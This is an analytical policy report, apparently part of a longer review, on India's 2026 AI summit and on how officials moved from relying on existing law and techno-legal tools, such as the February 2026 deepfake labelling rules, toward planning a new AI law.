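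Voice&Data reported that Vaishnaw apologised the next day to anyone who had faced problems and said a "war room" was dealing with complaints. The problems continued, as police closed roads to let important guests through and left other delegates stuck for hours. Deccan Herald's *Roads blocked, cabs barred, metro closed* (2026) reports that people walked kilometres to find a taxi because cars could not approach the venue and the nearest metro station was shut to passengers. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the International AI Safety Report, had to present it by video link because traffic kept him from the event.

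On 18 February, Krishnan announced that the exhibition would close to the public the next day because of security for Modi's inauguration, according to IANS's *India AI Expo Summit to remain closed on Feb 19* (2026). The extra day on 21 February therefore also made up for the public's lost day on 19 February.

Galgotias University's robot dog caused more embarrassment than the queues. Professor Neha Singh had presented it as the university's own and called it Orion on the state broadcaster DD News. Fortune (2026) reported that the robot's Chinese manufacturer sells it from $1,600. The university apologised, saying its representative was "ill-informed" and had no authority to speak to the press. Singh said she had not expressed herself clearly and that the maker's branding was still visible on the robot.

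Krishnan defended the decision not to check exhibits in advance. In NDTV's *Misinformation Can't Be Encouraged* (2026), he said that certification was for products on sale, and that organisers had to presume exhibitors knew what they were talking about. He added that if the ministry certified every exhibit, people would accuse it of "stifling innovation". His defence is reasonable for an exhibition with more than 300 stands, but it does not explain how the minister came to promote the robot.

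Vaishnaw's post had praised "Bharat's sovereign models" (Bharat is the Hindi name for India) above a video that included the robot dog, according to The News Minute. The government's fact-checkers replied that he had never said the robot was Indian, according to Asianet Newsable. His words did not make that claim, but the video placed a Chinese product among India's achievements. Vaishnaw said that officials had acted immediately against wrongdoing and that people should also look at the good work on display, according to Moneylife's *AI Expo*.

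### Evidence that would decide between the views

The officials' case depends on whether other developing countries gain access to AI because of the summit. A hospital or university abroad that had obtained computing power, data or a working tool through the Charter or one of the two Commons would be useful evidence. Within India, the best measure is how widely AI is used. According to Vismay Basu, only 3.5% of Indian firms pay for AI software or subscriptions, compared with 23.1% in the United States.

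The Geneva summit offers a partial test of the charge that New Delhi pushed safety aside. If governments and developers agree there to test for dangerous capabilities, New Delhi probably missed an opportunity. If even a small group of leading AI countries cannot agree, India's broad agenda was not the main obstacle.

The ministry could answer many of the remaining questions by publishing what it already holds. The consultation responses and early drafts would show whether companies changed the official texts more than unions and rights groups did. A yearly list of the pledged projects, with the amounts spent and the date each company first announced its plans, would show how much investment the summit brought.

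## Safety rules and room to innovate: how the officials' position changed

When the summit began, the officials believed India could manage AI with its existing laws, but by October 2026 Vaishnaw was promising a new law.

### The position they brought to New Delhi

MeitY released its AI governance guidelines on 5 November 2025, three months before the summit. Work on them began in 2023, when the government set up an advisory group under the Principal Scientific Adviser. A subcommittee that included Ravindran and Ghosh wrote a first draft, which drew more than 2,500 submissions. In July 2025 the ministry appointed a new committee, chaired by Ravindran, to review the comments and write the final text, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). Abhishek Singh and Kavita Bhatia, then the two most senior officials of the IndiaAI Mission, were members, so several people who ran the summit had also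 written the policy.

The committee adopted seven principles, which it called sutras. They are separate from the summit's three sutras. Most of them, such as trust, fairness and accountability, would fit almost any country's AI policy. The distinctive one is "Innovation over Restraint", which means that, other things being equal, the government should prefer responsible innovation to caution.

The committee concluded that, "given the current assessment of risks", India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage". Police could already use the Information Technology Act of 2000 and the criminal code against someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake. The data protection act covers developers who train models on personal data without consent. The committee wanted the existing regulators of finance, telecoms and other sectors to enforce such laws in their own fields, and to regulate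 the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

The committee also found gaps in existing law. The Information Technology Act protects "intermediaries", companies that store or pass on other people's material, from liability for what their users post. The term includes search engines and even cyber cafes. But an intermediary loses the protection if it modifies the material, and a chatbot generates its own answers. The committee thought the protection would not apply to many AI systems, and it wanted the act to specify who was liable. Another gap concerned prenatal scans. Indian law forbids using them to choose a child's sex, but someone could misuse an AI model that reads medical images to find out the sex of a foetus.

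The committee recommended targeted amendments for problems like these. Its long-term plan also included new laws for "emerging risks and capabilities", so it had postponed a decision on an AI law without ruling one out.

Krishnan defended the same position in public. "Our focus remains on using existing legislation wherever possible," he said at the release, according to the Press Information Bureau. Mondaq's *MeitY releases India AI Governance Guidelines* reports that he said the government had consciously avoided prescriptive regulation for the time being. On 19 December the government told the upper house of Parliament that India did not yet need a single law for all sectors, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

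### What the techno-legal approach means for deepfakes

The officials favoured a techno-legal approach over a general law. The committee defined this as building legal requirements into a system's design, so that "digital architecture enforces what law requires". Deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, recordings or videos of people or events, show how the approach works and where it falls short.

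Labelling and detection tools can help. Labelling tools mark a file when someone creates it, using either a visible notice or a watermark or hidden data that other software can read. Detection tools examine a file for signs that AI made it, so they can catch fakes that carry no mark. The Mission funds detection work through its safety component, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026).

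Neither kind of tool is reliable against a determined forger. The committee warned that malicious users can get around watermarks and similar tools, and that tracing content to its source can threaten people's privacy. Detection has to keep improving as fakes get better. Companies don't have to use either kind unless the law requires it.

MeitY created that duty by amending its rules for online platforms. It released a draft for consultation in October 2025, according to *Analysis IT (Intermediary Liability and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* by DSCI, an Indian data protection body. The ministry issued the final rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect on 20 February, according to Business Today's *Govt tightens rules on AI-generated content, mandates labels and faster takedowns* (2026).

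The rules apply to "synthetically generated information". The definition, quoted in *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* by the international law firm Freshfields, covers sound, images and video that a computer has created or altered so that they appear real, and that show a person or event in a way viewers are likely to take for genuine. It does not cover text, so a fake news article written by AI needs no label. Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content, takedown timelines reduced* adds that routine editing, translation, teaching materials and research are exempt if they do not mislead.

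The main duties are these:

- Services that let people make or spread synthetic content must label it prominently. Where technically feasible, they must also embed permanent data, including a unique identifier, that points to the computer resource used to make it.
- Large social media platforms must ask users before publication whether their content is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label what they find. Lexplosion's *MeitY notifies Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code)*, from a compliance company, adds that the rules forbid removing the labels or embedded data.
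- Platforms must take down content within three hours of an order from a court or a competent authority. The earlier limit was 36 hours, according to the German broadcaster DW.

The rules are likely to work well for ordinary users and honest companies, but less well against the people who do most of the damage. For example, someone might make a fake video in which the head of a bank announces that the bank is closing. If they use a service that follows the rules, the video carries a label and an identifier, and a platform can recognise it at once. If they use other software and lie when uploading the video, the platform has to rely on its own detection tools. If those fail, the last safeguard is an order to remove the video, which comes only after somebody has noticed it and complained, and depositors could have emptied their accounts by then.

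The shorter, three-hour limit helps to stop a fake from spreading, but it also leaves a platform very little time to question a removal order against genuine material. DW notes that Indian authorities can order the removal of anything they consider illegal, including under laws on national security and public order.

The ministry has since drafted a stricter rule that would require the label on a synthetic video to stay visible for the video's whole length, according to Rediff's *India May Need New Legal Framework For AI, Says Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026).

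The February rules took about four months from draft to enforcement, which shows that MeitY can regulate some uses of AI fairly quickly under an act passed in 2000. But it wrote these rules for companies that host or distribute content, so they do little about a developer whose model could help someone attack a power grid.

### The IndiaAI Safety Institute and the companies' pledges

India relied on expert advice and voluntary promises to address risks in the models themselves. The IndiaAI Safety Institute was to provide the advice. The committee wanted it to test AI systems, draft standards, study new risks and represent India in the international network of safety institutes. It would be a small central office connected to other institutions, a "hub-and-spoke" model. Sector regulators would remain responsible for enforcement, so the institute could report a dangerous model but could not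 stop a company from releasing it.

The institute's status is unclear. In his foreword to the guidelines, Krishnan wrote that the Mission had already instituted it. The committee called it "recently established" and asked the government to give it adequate resources. But in October 2026 the Mission still had not formally set it up. So far the institute has probably been more a name for the Mission's safety research projects than an organisation with its own staff.

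At the summit, 13 developers of frontier models made the Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The pledges on usage data and on testing in more languages would be useful to India. Usage data could show which jobs are changing, and wider testing could reveal a model that refuses a harmful request in English but answers it in Tamil. But no developer promised to hold back a model with dangerous capabilities.

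Nobody appears to be checking whether the companies keep their pledges. Outsiders can see whether a developer publishes usage data, although the developer decides what to include. Testing is harder to check, since a company could add a few languages to its tests and not publish the results. The committee had suggested several ways to hold companies to voluntary pledges, including outside audits, published test results and hearings before Parliament. Auditing the pledges would be a natural first job for the Safety Institute.

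### Reasons to wait, and reasons not to

The first argument for restraint is that regulation struggles to keep up with AI. The committee made this argument and gave the example of AI agents, systems that act on their own and work with one another. Rules written for chatbots might not suit them. In July 2026, after he had come to accept the idea of a law, Krishnan similarly said that it would be difficult to keep it up to date with the technology.

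The committee also worried about the burden on new companies, so it advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless necessary. Unlike a multinational, a start-up that depends on the Mission's subsidised chips probably cannot afford a compliance department. India also has more to gain from using AI than from leading the world in regulating it. The committee expected wide adoption to raise productivity and bring services to people who lack them.

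The committee also proposed a national database of AI incidents, to which companies could report harms without fear of penalties. India could then base its rules on what had gone wrong there instead of copying another country's list of risks. This is sensible, but the government had decided to wait for evidence before it had a good way to collect it, since the committee expected only to prepare for the database in the short term and to start running it later.

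The main objection to voluntary measures is that companies can ignore them. The committee accepted that the measures lack legal force, and hoped that incentives such as public certification would persuade companies to take part. Marília Maciel's criticism of the summit's voluntary schemes applies equally to this domestic policy.

The risk of waiting also depends on the type of harm. Regulators can learn from deepfakes, because there are many of them and most do limited damage. They may not get a second chance with a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals, or with an AI system that its operators can no longer control. Loss of control was among the risks that Mark Brakel had found missing from the summit's official outcome, though the committee listed it along with attacks on critical infrastructure. The committee recommended human oversight in sensitive sectors, and automatic cut-offs where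 events move too fast for people to intervene. But companies could decline to follow these recommendations.

The arguments about speed and burden are weaker against a narrow law than against a broad one. Parliament could set general duties and let MeitY update the technical details, much as it did with its February rules. Parliament could also limit the duties to developers of frontier models, nearly all of which are American or Chinese, and exempt Indian start-ups. Enforcement would then be difficult, because a foreign developer might respond to strict Indian rules by withholding its best models, which India needs for its own cybersecurity.

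### The change, from June to October 2026

At the summit, Vaishnaw promised that the Mission's next phase would focus on safety. His promise applied to a spending programme and did not change the government's position on legislation.

That position began to shift in public on 9 June. In an interview with the news agency PTI, which Rediff carried, Vaishnaw said there was "a requirement for a new law" because AI had changed the world so much since the Information Technology Act. He said the ministry was talking to the industry and would balance innovation against regulation. The act's age does not explain why he changed his mind, since it was nearly as old in November.

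Krishnan followed on 3 July, at a cybersecurity event run by an industry association. He said existing law had been adequate for India's first concerns about AI, such as deepfakes, but that the country might now need a new law, according to *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026). *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (The Pioneer, 2026) reports that he said his officials could draft a bill, but that he could not comment on when it would come out.

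Krishnan gave a fuller reason later that month, telling NDTV Profit that the United States had been the loudest opponent of AI regulation, "but today they're regulating access to certain frontier models". He saw this as a sign of how far thinking had moved, according to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). India had also exchanged ideas on regulation with the European Union and members of Pax Silica, an American-led technology initiative.

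The American example makes an Indian law easier to defend, since India would no longer look like an outlier among countries that want AI investment. It is less helpful as a guide to what the law should contain, because the United States can restrict who uses models built by its own companies, while India mostly uses models built elsewhere. India therefore needs rules on how foreign developers test their products and what they tell Indian regulators about the risks. Krishnan said there should be safeguards that AI platforms "must follow", which is firmer language than any in the summit's pledges.

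On 8 October, at the Indian launch of the World Bank's annual development report, Vaishnaw said he would ask his department to produce a consultation paper on regulation within a month. Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026) put his message in its headline. The paper would cover safety, deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological harm and training for workers, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026) quotes him as saying it would "form the basis for the regulations on AI". His wording suggests that the department had not yet begun the paper in earnest, three months after Krishnan said the conversation had started.

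Vaishnaw went further at an NDTV conference on 23 October. He said AI's risks had crossed a "threshold" and that legislation was now needed, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). He also wanted the countries with the strongest AI industries to agree on principles for evaluating the technology, and said human oversight should cover AI systems and their uses. EconoTimes noted that he did not explain what had changed his view.

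Cybersecurity is the most likely explanation. Krishnan first called for a law at a cybersecurity event, soon after Ravindran had raised the hacking abilities of new models, and Vaishnaw put the subject on his list for the paper. The American restrictions probably mattered too. But neither official has connected the decision to a particular model or incident.

### What stayed the same

Much of the earlier policy survived. On 8 October Vaishnaw repeated that the government could not regulate AI "by law alone" and needed a "techno-legal solution". That phrase, once part of the case against a new statute, now described what the statute should be combined with. He also said that industry had to take "the primary responsibility" for cybersecurity, deepfakes and harm to users, which is close to the committee's reliance on voluntary measures. He did not say whether a law would make that responsibility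 a legal duty.

The officials still wanted to leave room for innovation. Krishnan said in July that regulation "shouldn't stifle innovation", and IANS reported that India did not intend to copy the EU's comprehensive AI Act. In the same speech in which he promised the consultation paper, Vaishnaw announced plans to secure another 10,000 GPUs for developers, starting with a tender for 5,000.

The main change was in how the officials judged the risks. The committee had based its advice against a new law on the risks it saw in 2025, and had left new legislation to the last stage of its plan. Vaishnaw reached that stage within a year. He can fairly claim to have followed the guidelines, although at the summit the officials gave no hint that they expected to move so soon.

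### The late consultation paper

Vaishnaw's deadline passed in early November. He had already softened it on 23 October by promising the paper in the "coming weeks". On 6 December, Hindustan Times reported that the paper was still delayed and that MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models. As context for the delay, the newspaper described global concerns about AI and encryption, the technology that keeps payments and private messages secure.

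New models could be a good reason for a short delay if they change what the ministry needs to ask. For example, a paper written in October might cover encryption too briefly. But developers now release stronger models every few weeks, so the ministry could give the same reason at the next deadline. Being out of date also matters least at the consultation stage, because the ministry is collecting views and can revise its proposals afterwards. MeitY could publish the parts on deepfakes and liability, which the committee already studied in 2025, and add questions about the newest models later.
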